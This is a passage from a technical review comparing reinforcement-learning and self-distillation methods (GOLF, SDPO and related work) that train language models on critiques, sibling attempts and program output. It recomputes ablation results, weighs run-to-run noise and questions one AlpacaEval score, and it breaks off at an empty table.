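GOLF outperforms imitation and constant injection by almost the same margin, 13.41 and 13.56 points. The paper reports these gaps as improvements of 37.10% and 27.37%, which makes the first choice look more important, but the first percentage is relative to the imitation variant's score and the second is relative to GOLF's.

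Both variants scored below plain GRPO, even though they used critiques and the model's other attempts as feedback and GRPO used neither. A poor way of learning from good feedback can therefore cancel its benefit.

Imitation scored 34.62 on WildBench, a test with requests from real users, which was slightly above GOLF. On creative writing it scored only 44.41, compared with 53.96 for the untrained model. Huang and colleagues report only one setting for the strength of imitation, so a different one might have done better. But imitation also did poorly in the LUFFY paper. When Yan and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with direct imitation of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the average score on their math tests was 40.1, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone. The model's answers became even longer than the solutions it was imitating.

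Injecting a refinement into every group can do harm because it also changes groups that already provide a training signal. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.5. Replacing a failure with a successful refinement reduces this to 0.375, so the model gets less credit for solutions it found without help. If seven attempts succeed, replacing the only failure makes every advantage zero and removes the signal. These calculations assume that the variant replaces a failed attempt, as GOLF does. When all the refinements fail, choosing the one with the highest reward could also inject a wrong answer.

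GRPO with 16 attempts generates as many answers as GOLF, so it controls for GOLF's extra sampling. It averaged 2.2 points more than GRPO with eight attempts, while GOLF averaged 10.7 points more. Extra sampling therefore explains only about a fifth of GOLF's gain. However, GOLF also has to process longer prompts than the control.

Huang and colleagues also report that GOLF's mixed update reduced the frequency of all-failed groups by 31.97%. The model may have learned to solve more problems by itself, but the paper doesn't say whether it counts the groups before or after injection. If it counts them after, part of the reduction is automatic, since a group with an injected success is no longer all-failed.

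The choice of test questions alone is unlikely to explain the large differences in these ablations. But training runs also vary, and the paper reports only one result for each version. It doesn't repeat the ablations on math or with another model.

### Does the model get better at using feedback?

GOLF's training on refinements should also help the model respond to feedback after training. Huang and colleagues tested this on part of *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Each problem has a checklist of ten yes-or-no questions on average, and a response passes only if it meets every item.

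The benchmark has two main settings. In self-refinement, the model tries to improve its response without being told what is wrong. In guided refinement, it is told which items it missed. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4% over five rounds with guidance, but only to 20.8% without it. Models told about only half of the items fixed those but still had trouble with the others. Small models made much less use of guidance, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 30.1%.

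Huang and colleagues trained this Llama model with GRPO and with GOLF and tested it in three fields. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed. The last column weights each field by its number of problems.

| Setting and training | Biology (11 problems) | Chemistry (18) | Law (142) | Average of the fields | All 171 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement, untrained | 9.09 | 8.33 | 23.94 | 13.79 | 21.3 |
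| Self-refinement, GRPO | 22.73 | 27.77 | 22.24 | 24.25 | 22.9 |
| Self-refinement, GOLF | 27.27 | 33.33 | 24.64 | 28.41 | 25.7 |
| Guided, untrained | 18.18 | 27.78 | 49.30 | 31.75 | 45.0 |
| Guided, GRPO | 27.78 | 55.55 | 45.07 | 42.80 | 45.1 |
| Guided, GOLF | 54.55 | 66.67 | 50.00 | 57.07 | 52.0 |

The average for guided refinement rose from 42.80 with GRPO to 57.07 with GOLF, a gain of 14.3 points. But this average gives the 11 biology problems the same weight as the 142 law problems. When all 171 problems count equally, the gain is 7 points, or about 12 problems (three in biology, two in chemistry and seven in law). If the two results came from separate samples of problems, the standard error would be about 5.4 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

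The same weighting removes GRPO's lead over the untrained model in guided refinement. GRPO's average is 11 points higher, but over all the problems the two are level because GRPO did worse on law. GOLF did better than the untrained model on law, but only by one problem.

The scores are also hard to compare with those of Lee and colleagues, who found that the untrained Llama model passed only about ten of all 1,000 problems (1.0%) after self-refinement. In the GOLF paper, the same model passed about 34 in law alone. The two evaluations must have differed, perhaps in the judge or in how strictly it applied the checklist.

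Even a reliable gain would not show that training the model to write refinements caused it. Unlike GRPO, GOLF also injects refinements, which could make the model better at the tasks in general. Separating the two effects would require a version of GOLF that injects refinements but doesn't train the model to write them, and Huang and colleagues don't report one.

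## How can both sources be used to grade an existing answer word by word?

GOLF uses feedback to produce a new answer and then trains on that answer. SDPO, the method of Hübotter and colleagues, uses feedback to reassess the answer the model has already written. If an error message makes one word of a failed program look like a bad choice, training can lower the probability of that word and leave the probabilities of the other words mostly unchanged.

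### How a model grades its own attempt

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to match the predictions of another (the teacher), which is usually stronger. In self-distillation, the same model has both roles. As the student it sees only the problem, and as the teacher it also sees feedback. SDPO does the following for each problem:

1. The model writes eight attempts.
2. A program checks them and returns its output, such as an error message or a failed test.
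3. For each attempt, the trainer builds a second prompt that contains the problem and some feedback. The feedback can be a successful sibling or the program's output on this attempt.
4. The trainer puts the original attempt after this prompt and computes the probability that the model now gives to each of its tokens. The model writes nothing new.
5. Training moves the model's predictions without feedback toward its predictions with feedback.

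Each token has its own advantage:

advantage of a token = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

Both probabilities also depend on the problem and on the earlier tokens of the attempt. The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if the probability stays the same. In GRPO, by contrast, every token in an attempt has the same advantage, the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward.

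GOLF uses the same two probabilities as SDPO but inverts the ratio. In GOLF, the ratio only adjusts how strongly a token counts, and the reward determines whether the token's probability should go up or down. In SDPO, the ratio also determines the direction, and the reward doesn't appear in the formula.

SDPO also computes advantages for the most likely alternatives at each position, 20 of them in the coding experiments, so training can raise the probability of a better token that the model didn't choose. The basic loss at each position is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If p(v) is the probability of token v without feedback and q(v) is its probability with feedback, then

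loss = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Training holds q fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. Differentiating the loss shows that each token's log-probability gets a push of

p(v) × log(q(v) / p(v))

which is its advantage multiplied by its probability without feedback. (The derivative has one more term, but it is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.) A token that the model almost never chooses therefore gets only a weak push, however strongly the feedback favours it.

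SDPO generates no more text than GRPO, while GOLF generates roughly twice as much. Computing the probabilities of an existing attempt is much faster than generating a new one, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

When every attempt in a group fails, SDPO can still get a training signal from the program's output, as long as that output changes the model's predictions. The other attempts can't help in this case, because SDPO uses only successful ones, whereas GOLF also uses failed ones.

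### A short example in code

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the fix is to delete `+ 1`. Although the feedback contained no corrected code, it changed the model's predictions mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range.

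The paper shows these changes as colours, so the probabilities below are invented. Suppose one of the other seven attempts succeeded, which gives each failure a GRPO advantage of −0.125.

| Token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return`, as written | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.125 |
| `+`, as written | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.125 |
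| `)`, instead of `+` | 0.10 | 0.90 | +2.20 | none |

GRPO lowers the probability of every token in the failed program, including the harmless `return`. SDPO makes `+` less likely and the closing bracket more likely. If all eight attempts had failed, the GRPO advantages would be zero, but the SDPO advantages would stay the same.

Multiplying each advantage by the token's probability without feedback gives a push of −1.98 for `+` and +0.22 for the bracket. If the model had originally given the bracket a probability of 0.001, the bracket's advantage would be larger (6.80), but the push would be only about 0.007. This grading works best when the model already gives the right choice a reasonable probability.

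### What SDPO gained over scores alone

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

The model trained on the same 131 problems it was evaluated on, using a random half of the evaluation tests. The result therefore shows how well the model learned to solve these problems, but not how well it would do on new ones. GRPO had the same advantage, but SDPO's feedback could also include the inputs and expected outputs of failed tests.

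The gain could come from the extra information in the feedback or from grading each token separately. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the SDPO advantages over each attempt, so that all its tokens got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the extra information helped by itself. Grading each token separately worked better, and also grading the likely alternatives to each token worked best.

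A second set of experiments, on science questions and software tools, used only successful siblings as feedback and had separate test questions. Across five tasks and two models, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Most of this gain came from Olmo3-7B-Instruct on chemistry, which scored 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. The average gain in the other nine cases was about one point, and SDPO did worse than GRPO in three of them.

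### Program output, siblings or both?

Hübotter and colleagues also compared different kinds of feedback on the coding problems. They first measured how often the untrained model solved the problems when it wrote new answers with the feedback in its prompt. Then they trained the model with each kind of feedback and tested it without any. The last column shows how often the untrained model's new answers produced the same program output as its original attempt, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

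| Feedback | Accuracy before training, with feedback | Accuracy after training, without feedback | Same output as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program output | 32.5% | 39.9% | 13.7% |
| Successful sibling | 42.4% | 42.6% | 12.1% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% | 10.1% |
| Both, and the failed attempt itself | 39.3% | 44.5% | 30.0% |

Adding program output to siblings improved accuracy by only 0.1 points before training, but by 5.7 points after training. Each result is an average of three training runs, and the accuracies after training had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 points across runs. The standard error of the later difference is therefore about 1.1 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

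With only one source, the model scored close to GRPO's 41.2%, although GRPO trained slightly longer (80 steps instead of 60). Only combining both sources clearly beat learning from scores alone. This is a much stronger result for mixed feedback than the 14 extra problems in the GOLF study, but the external source here was a program's output instead of a written critique.

### Did the two sources ever share a prompt?

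How to interpret the result depends on when the prompt includes the program's output. In the paper's template, the output appears only if no attempt in the group succeeded. The released code follows the same rule by default. Its setting, `environment_feedback_only_without_solution`, is listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation (SDPO)* (2026), a catalogue page that reproduces the code's documentation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who found that SDPO learned little from environment feedback without successful siblings, describe its prompt in the same way.

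Hübotter and colleagues mention no other setting for their comparison, so the rule probably applied there too, but the code doesn't always match the paper. For example, a successful attempt serves as its own correct solution in the paper's template, but the code prevents this by default.

If the rule did apply, the two sources never appeared in the same prompt. Failed attempts were graded against a successful attempt at the same problem if there was one, and using the program's output if all eight had failed.

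This would explain why mixing the two sources helped so little before training and so much after. Before training, the program's output could only help with problems the whole group had failed, and the model could rarely solve those in one more try. During training, the model with only siblings had nothing to learn from on those problems, while the model with both sources could learn a little from each failure.

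On this interpretation, the two sources complement each other because one is available when the other is missing. The experiment wouldn't show whether an error message helps a model that can already see a correct solution.

In another implementation of the method, documented in Hugging Face's *SDPO*, the same setting is off by default, so both sources can appear together if users enable environment feedback. Training the same model with the setting on and off would be an easy way to separate the benefit of covering more problems from the benefit of seeing both sources at once.

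### Learning before the first success

A separate experiment shows that program output can help even if the model can't use it to solve a problem immediately. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one hard programming problem at a time until it found a solution. Until then, the model had no successful attempts to learn from, so the program's output was the only feedback.

For nine of these problems, the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. With SDPO training on feedback, the model found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for fresh attempts and 35.6% when it kept reading earlier feedback without training. The GOLF study lacks this comparison with fresh attempts.

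At the start of the full experiment, the model never solved 15 of the 19 hard problems, even with feedback in its prompt. Its predictions were still useful for grading. A model that can't write a correct program may still identify the line that caused a crash, and many small corrections can add up to a solution.

However, the benefit varied between problems. On eight of the 19, SDPO needed more attempts on average than fresh sampling. SDPO solved only one problem that neither fresh sampling nor repeated feedback could solve.

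### Why the failed attempt should stay out of the prompt

In the feedback comparison, adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered the trained model's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. It also made the model's token choices much less random, lowering their average entropy from 0.38 to 0.23. Before training, adding the failed attempt tripled the share of answers that produced the same output as that attempt.

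The likely cause is copying, which also affected the Lean proofs in Li and Li's experiments. SDPO always predicts each token of an attempt from the tokens before it. But if the prompt contains the whole attempt, the model can copy the next token from there. This raises the probability of every token, including the mistakes, so a mistake can get a positive advantage.

The experiment on hard problems had a similar result. When the model tried again without training, it did much better if its prompt contained only the feedback on earlier attempts than if it also contained the attempts themselves.

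### Blending the grades with the score

SDPO's grades depend on how well the model uses feedback. If a small model misinterprets an error message, training reinforces the misinterpretation. GRPO's advantages don't have this problem, because they come directly from the rewards, but they are noisy and don't identify the mistake. Hübotter and colleagues therefore tried a weighted average of the two:

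combined advantage = λ × GRPO advantage + (1 − λ) × SDPO advantage

They used λ = 0.9. In the earlier code example, the `+` would get an advantage of 0.9 × (−0.125) + 0.1 × (−2.20), or about −0.33, and `return` would get about −0.11. Even with a weight of 0.1, SDPO contributes more than GRPO at the mistake because its advantages can be much larger in magnitude.

The blend did much better than SDPO alone on Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, and slightly worse on Qwen3-8B. This fits the results of SDPO alone, whose lead over GRPO grew with model size. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that the score can be harmful when the model is strong. Another possibility is that λ = 0.9 gave the score too much weight for the larger model.

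### Training the model to use feedback

SDPO does not directly train the model to make better use of feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) argues that this eventually limits what the student can learn. As the student learns the simple corrections, the same feedback changes its predictions less and less. The paper's method therefore alternates between training the teacher and training the student, which are still the same model with different prompts.

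To train the teacher, the method adds up the SDPO advantages of all the tokens in an attempt. The total, multiplied by a constant β, measures how much the feedback raises the probability of the whole attempt:

s = β × log(probability of the attempt with feedback / probability without feedback)

A good teacher should give successful attempts a higher s than failed ones. The method sets a threshold δ halfway between the recent averages for successes and failures, and uses these losses:

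loss for a success = −log σ(s − δ)

loss for a failure = −log σ(δ − s)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose δ = 2. A failed attempt with s = 1 is on the correct side of the threshold and has a loss of 0.31. A failed attempt with s = 4 has a loss of 2.13, so training strongly lowers the attempt's probability given the feedback. The student then learns from the improved teacher as in SDPO.

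The losses don't require a success and a failure with the same prompt, so each attempt can have different feedback. Li and colleagues use the method with three sources of feedback: program output, contrasting sibling attempts, and critiques the model writes itself. On science and programming tasks, it outperformed earlier self-distillation methods and reinforcement learning on scores.

Training the model to predict the feedback can also improve the teacher. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this for agents, models that complete tasks by using software tools. The model learns to predict the tool's response to each action and uses the actual response to grade that action. With Qwen3-8B, this method beat SDPO by 6.4 points on simulated customer service and 10.7 points on tasks in simulated apps.

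It beat GRPO by only 4.1 and 3.6 points, so SDPO scored below GRPO on both. Without task rewards, the agents trained by self-distillation couldn't identify successful sibling attempts to learn from. SDPO therefore again had little success with program output alone, although its results on single hard problems show that such output can sometimes be enough.

Another choice is whether the teacher should change as the student learns. In SDPO's coding experiments, training eventually broke down when the teacher always matched the current student, and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start of training, and 49.3% and 50.6% with two versions that changed slowly. Other papers found that a frozen teacher works better than a changing one.

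*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on 1,200 training runs. Accuracy on the new task rose as the teacher followed the student more quickly, but fell once the rate passed a point that depended on the task and the model. Either kind of teacher can therefore look better in a study that tries only one rate.

### Matching the feedback to the attempt

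A successful sibling may solve the problem by a different method from the attempt it is used to grade. Many correct tokens in the attempt may then become less likely only because the sibling expresses things differently. Kara and Ersoy (2026) studied the same problem with complete reference solutions in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 math problems in two ways. In one, the teacher's prompt contained the reference solution. In the other, it contained a correction by QwQ-32B, a much larger model that could see both the reference solution and the attempt. They told QwQ-32B to copy the correct steps word for word and fix the wrong ones while staying close to the original reasoning.

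| Training | Accuracy | Majority vote of 12 | Pass@12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Step-by-step correction | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

The test had only 30 problems, so the difference in pass@12 between the last two rows is one problem. Kara and Ersoy also used those 30 problems to choose the best point in training separately for each measure, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

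The grades of individual tokens are clearer evidence. Grading with the reference solution gave nearly every token in one fully correct attempt a negative advantage, while grading with the step-by-step correction gave the tokens in that attempt positive advantages. In an attempt with an error, the correction gave positive advantages to tokens before the wrong step and sharply negative ones to tokens just after it.

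The feedback had to repeat the correct steps, because when it only stated that a step was correct, the tokens in that step still tended to get negative advantages. The model's tendency to copy from its prompt made including a failed attempt harmful in SDPO, but it helps here because the prompt repeats the correct steps and replaces the mistakes.

However, the method loses its advantage when an attempt contains nothing worth keeping. In one example, the model guessed at values until it ran out of space. The larger model responded with a complete new solution, and the grades looked much like those from a reference solution. Many attempts in groups where every attempt failed may be like this.

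Siblings should cause fewer false penalties than reference solutions, because the same model wrote them and they are more likely to share its style. A successful sibling could also replace the reference solution in this method. A critic could compare it with a failed attempt and write a correction that follows the failed attempt step by step. That would combine the two sources before grading begins, without requiring an expert solution.

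### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

On average, SDPO's answers to the science and tool questions were less than a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues consider this a benefit. In a chemistry example, the model trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated the same calculation and chose the wrong answer. The model trained with SDPO reached the right answer in about one seventh as many tokens.

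On harder math problems, the same tendency can be harmful. In *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained five models on math and combined the GRPO advantage with a grade for each token. The feedback stated whether the attempt was correct and included a successful sibling or, if there was none, a solution from the dataset. The table shows the highest average accuracy on five math tests reached during training.

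| Model | Untrained | GRPO | With self-distillation | With the grades reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7% | 57.4% | 30.6% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47.6% | 51.3% | 45.9% | 62.8% |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct | 40.4% | 43.0% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Olmo3-7B-Think | 62.0% | 64.1% | 62.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 66.8% |

Self-distillation scored below GRPO on every model, and on Qwen3-8B it eliminated most of GRPO's gain. In the grades, Shen and colleagues found strongly negative advantages for words such as "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". These words become less likely when the solution is in the prompt, because the model doesn't need to consider alternatives. But without the solution, the model may need to reconsider its approach to find the answer.

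This is a subtler version of the leaked answers in *LANPO*. The model learns to write as if it already had the answer, but doesn't copy it. The harm should depend on how much searching the task requires. A chemistry question that the model can answer from what it has learned may require little searching, while a competition problem often takes several failed attempts.

Shen and colleagues respond by reversing the grades, so that training raises the probability of tokens that the solution makes less likely. They also limit how strongly training can raise it, and turn the grades off when the teacher's predictions become too certain. The last column shows the resulting scores. On the hardest test, Qwen3-8B scored about 13 points higher with this method than with GRPO when given one attempt, and still 7 to 10 points higher when given 32, so the method also helped it solve a wider range of problems.

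Reversal can't be right for every kind of feedback. In the `range` example, it would raise the probability of the mistaken `+`, because the feedback made that token less likely. The GRPO advantage would have to counteract this. Shen and colleagues also tested reversal on programming, but it improved on GRPO by only 1.2 and 2.3 points. The feedback they describe contained solutions and verdicts instead of specific criticism.

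Training the teacher doesn't remove the problem either. Li and colleagues found that their method delayed the collapse of training on difficult math problems and with base models, which haven't learned to follow instructions. But ordinary reinforcement learning on scores worked best in both settings.

Kara and Ersoy, by contrast, found a large advantage for self-distillation on math, even with a complete solution as feedback. Their model was smaller, and training cut off its answers at 2,048 tokens, which left little room for long searches. They also let the teacher reason at length, and their self-distilled models wrote longer answers than the one trained with GRPO. With so many differences between the studies, it isn't clear which matters most.

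## Do models trained on both sources become more accurate than models trained on one?

Huang and colleagues trained models with GOLF on chat, math, instruction following and code. On average, these models scored higher than models trained with GRPO, which uses only scores as feedback, or with Critique-GRPO, which uses critiques but not the model's other attempts. But GOLF also generates about twice as many answers as GRPO and trains the model to refine them, so its advantage could have several causes. A more direct test is to train with GOLF again after removing either the critiques or the other attempts.

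### Results on chat

For chat, the paper uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B, with 7,500 training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Every method went through the prompts twice, and the paper reports the best performance during training. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the models on five benchmarks. One of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. Its two scores are the share of comparisons the model wins and a length-controlled version of that share, which corrects for judges preferring longer answers.

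The table shows the average of the six scores. For Llama, it also shows the average without the length-controlled score, which strongly affects the result.

| Training | Llama, six scores | Llama, without the length-controlled score | Qwen, six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.30 | 22.80 | 53.95 |
| GRPO, rewards from 1 to 10 | 35.79 | 35.95 | 62.99 |
| GRPO, rewards for beating GPT-4o's answer | 39.94 | 39.29 | 66.97 |
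| GRPO, rewards based on a checklist | 40.11 | 40.91 | 67.08 |
| Critique-GRPO | 40.92 | 40.44 | 66.96 |
| GOLF | 50.19 | 46.30 | 69.26 |

The fairest baseline is GRPO with a reward for beating GPT-4o's answer, because Critique-GRPO and GOLF use the same reward. Critique-GRPO scored one point higher than this baseline on Llama and no higher on Qwen. GOLF scored 10.3 points higher on Llama and 2.3 points higher on Qwen.

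On Llama, GOLF's average score is 9.27 points higher than Critique-GRPO's. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, where GOLF scored 69.67 and Critique-GRPO 43.31, accounts for 4.4 of those points. Without that benchmark, the average lead is still large, at 5.9 points. On Arena-Hard v2, a set of 500 difficult requests from users, GOLF won 25.03% of comparisons and Critique-GRPO won 13.73%. The standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain it.

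The gain on Qwen is much smaller, and GOLF scored lower than every other trained version on the older Arena-Hard v1. The untrained Qwen model already wins 55% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 32% for Llama. It probably has fewer groups in training where every attempt fails, and GOLF injects refinements only into those groups.

### Results on math, instructions and code

On math and instruction following, a program assigns the rewards, so the results don't depend on a judge's preferences. Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 4,000 math problems, and separately on 3,798 prompts with requirements that a program can check. The math column averages accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The instruction column averages scores on IFEval and IFBench. IFBench includes kinds of requirements that aren't in the training prompts.

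| Training | Qwen-3-4B, math | Qwen-3-4B, instructions | Qwen-3-8B, math | Qwen-3-8B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 52.6 | 36.3 | 55.3 |
| GRPO | 51.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
| Critique-GRPO | 52.6 | 60.4 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| GOLF | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.3 | 63.1 |

GOLF beat GRPO by about three points in all four columns, and it beat both methods on every benchmark. The consistency is encouraging, although most of the improvement over the untrained models came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Two methods that imitate text instead of learning from rewards did worse than GRPO. On math with the larger model, imitating refinements scored 45.8 and imitating critiques scored 48.6.

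Critique-GRPO again improved little on GRPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it did slightly worse than GRPO on math, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who developed Critique-GRPO, reported clear gains with a model of the same size. Their tests and settings differed, but Critique-GRPO, GOLF's main competitor, may have performed worse in this comparison than it could have.

On code, GOLF reached almost the same accuracy as SDPO, the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues. Both used the 131 LiveCodeBench problems and feedback from running the programs. With Qwen-3-8B, GOLF reached 47.71% accuracy, SDPO 47.51% and GRPO 44.08%. Each figure is the best result during 100 training steps, with four answers per problem. The gap between GOLF and SDPO is therefore about one correct answer out of 524.

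SDPO learns from a model's other successful attempts at the same problem and GOLF learns from failed ones, so Huang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. In SDPO's ablation on code, using program output together with other attempts scored 5.7 points higher than using other attempts alone. The GOLF paper doesn't include an ablation of feedback sources on code.

### Removing one source at a time

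For the other three kinds of task, the paper tests two reduced versions of GOLF. In the version without siblings, the model refines one failed attempt using the critique of that attempt. In the version without critiques, it sees its failed attempts but no comments on them. The chat ablation uses Llama and four of the benchmarks. The other two ablations use Qwen-3-8B.

The paper reports the losses as percentages of GOLF's score. The table compares them with percentages recomputed from the benchmark scores in its appendix.

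| Task | GOLF | Without siblings | Without critiques | Reported losses | Recomputed losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 48.83 | 42.89 | 39.62 | 12.2% and 18.9% | 12.2% and 18.9% |
| Math | 60.29 | 58.46 | 58.15 | 6.6% and 4.9% | 3.0% and 3.6% |
| Instructions | 63.07 | 61.78 | 60.81 | 2.0% and 3.6% | 2.0% and 3.6% |

For chat, the appendix lists GOLF's average over six scores, 50.19, but the averages for the reduced versions cover only four. The paper's percentages use GOLF's comparable four-score average, 48.83.

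For math, the reported losses don't match the scores. Leaving out AMC 2023 gives losses of 6.8% and 5.1%, which are close to the reported figures but not equal. The error also changes the ranking, because siblings matter more than critiques for math in the paper's text, but critiques matter slightly more in the three-benchmark average.

Removing the critiques lowered the score on all nine benchmarks. Removing the siblings lowered it on seven, but raised it from 80.74 to 82.06 on AMC 2023 and from 34.42 to 37.30 on WildBench. If removing the siblings had no effect and the benchmark results were independent, GOLF would still have a 9% chance of outscoring the version without siblings on at least seven benchmarks. The results aren't independent, because one trained model produces all the results for a kind of task, so the true chance is probably higher.

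The math differences are small in absolute terms. Of the 100 problems in the three competitions, GOLF solves 62.3 on average, compared with 60.8 without siblings and 60.3 without critiques. On IFEval, which has just over 500 prompts, removing the siblings results in about five fewer correct responses, and removing the critiques results in about ten fewer.

### Could the differences come from luck in training?

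Huang and colleagues give only one result for each version, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the losses.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three runs of GRPO with different random seeds, on a benchmark suite that includes the same three math competitions. The runs averaged 39.69, 38.65 and 38.04 on the three competitions, so the best and worst differ by 1.65 points, nearly as much as the 1.83 points GOLF lost without siblings. If GOLF's runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the losses of 1.83 and 2.15 points would be between one and a half and two standard errors. Three runs of another model give only a rough estimate, but they show that a second run could shrink either loss considerably.

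Differences on a single competition are even less reliable. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), three GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 1.92 points on AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.33 points. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. On AIME, the variant's accuracy was 1 point higher in one pair of runs, 0.1 points lower in another and 0.5 points lower in the third. From the first pair alone, the variant would have seemed more accurate.

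Sampling more answers per problem reduces some of this noise, but the number used for GOLF is unclear. The paper states that it was eight, which would make 240 answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but no whole number of correct answers out of 240 gives GOLF's score of 58.49%. Most of the imitation methods' scores fit 240 answers, so the reinforcement learning methods may have had more. More answers would make each score more precise, but they wouldn't remove the variation between training runs.

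### What each ablation removes

Removing the model's other attempts from GOLF also removes their critiques. The full method can show the model eight failed attempts with eight critiques, while the reduced version shows one of each. In chat, a critique of one attempt may mention a missing point that another attempt also lacks, so some of the drop in performance could come from having fewer critiques. Keeping all the critiques and deleting only the text of the other attempts would separate the two effects.

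The math ablation avoids this issue because every failed attempt at a problem gets the same critique, which states the correct answer. It is the cleanest test in the paper of whether the text of other attempts helps, and it shows a gain of 1.8 points.

However, the same design makes math a weak test of critiques. In the rescue experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a diagnosis of the attempt helped far more than the correct answer, and in the training runs by Kara and Ersoy, it helped more than a full solution. The 2.1-point loss without critiques measures the value of the answer, and a diagnosis might help more. If critiques included a diagnosis, siblings might add less, because the diagnosis can already contain the missing step, or they might add more, because it could help the model choose among the ideas in them.

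The paper also doesn't include a version of GOLF that uses neither source. In that version, the model would write eight extra answers given only the problem, and GOLF would inject a successful one. This would show how much of GOLF's gain comes from extra tries and injection, and whether the sources complement each other in the strict sense, with a joint gain larger than the sum of their separate gains.

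### An unusual AlpacaEval score

Much of GOLF's advantage in the chat ablation comes from one benchmark, length-controlled AlpacaEval, where it scored 69.67, compared with 52.70 without siblings and 51.00 without critiques. In the four-benchmark average, these gaps account for 4.2 of the 5.9 points lost without siblings and 4.7 of the 9.2 lost without critiques.

One reason to check this number is the unusually large effect of length control. As *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains, length control uses a statistical model to separate the effect of length from that of quality, then estimates how often the language model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. This raises the win rate of Llama trained with GOLF by 16.3 points, from 53.42% to 69.67%. For the other eleven models in the GOLF paper's chat results, the change is between −6.1 and +3.5 points.

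A large upward correction is possible if a model writes much shorter answers than the reference and the judge prefers long ones. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, so readers can't check the first condition. The second seems doubtful for GPT-4o, the judge in these tests. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured how much several judges prefer padded answers and found GPT-4o almost neutral, at −0.04, while three others scored between +0.24 and +0.44. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found very little length bias in all 21 judges it audited. Both studies used other sets of answers, so GPT-4o may have behaved differently on AlpacaEval.

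The learning curves in the GOLF paper also seem inconsistent with the table. According to the accompanying text, GOLF ends 12.7% above GRPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval. GRPO scores 43.19 in the table, so GOLF would score about 48.7. A score of 69.67 would be 61% higher than GRPO's. The AlpacaEval curve's vertical axis is labeled from 35 to 50, which also fits the lower score better.

But the paper repeats 69.67 in every table with this score, and its averages are correct only with that value, so it isn't a typing error made after the averages were calculated. The percentages for the other two curves don't match the tables either. The gain on WildBench is 85.2% in the text but 35% in the table, and the gain on Arena-Hard v2 is 70.7% in the text but 88% in the table. The curves may therefore show different measurements from the tables.

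The curves may also stop before the end of training. Two passes through 7,500 prompts, with 64 prompts per step, take about 234 steps, but the horizontal axis of the AlpacaEval curve ends at 180. The table reports the best performance, which could have come later. The score would then have had to rise by about 20 points in the last quarter of training, after the curve had supposedly levelled off.

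A corrected version could resolve the question, but the submission history in March 2026 listed only the original, which Huang and colleagues submitted on 4 March. The published evidence doesn't establish that the number is wrong. It does make it risky to base the chat conclusion on it, so it helps to see what happens with other values:

| GOLF's AlpacaEval score | Loss without siblings | Loss without critiques |
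|---|---|---|
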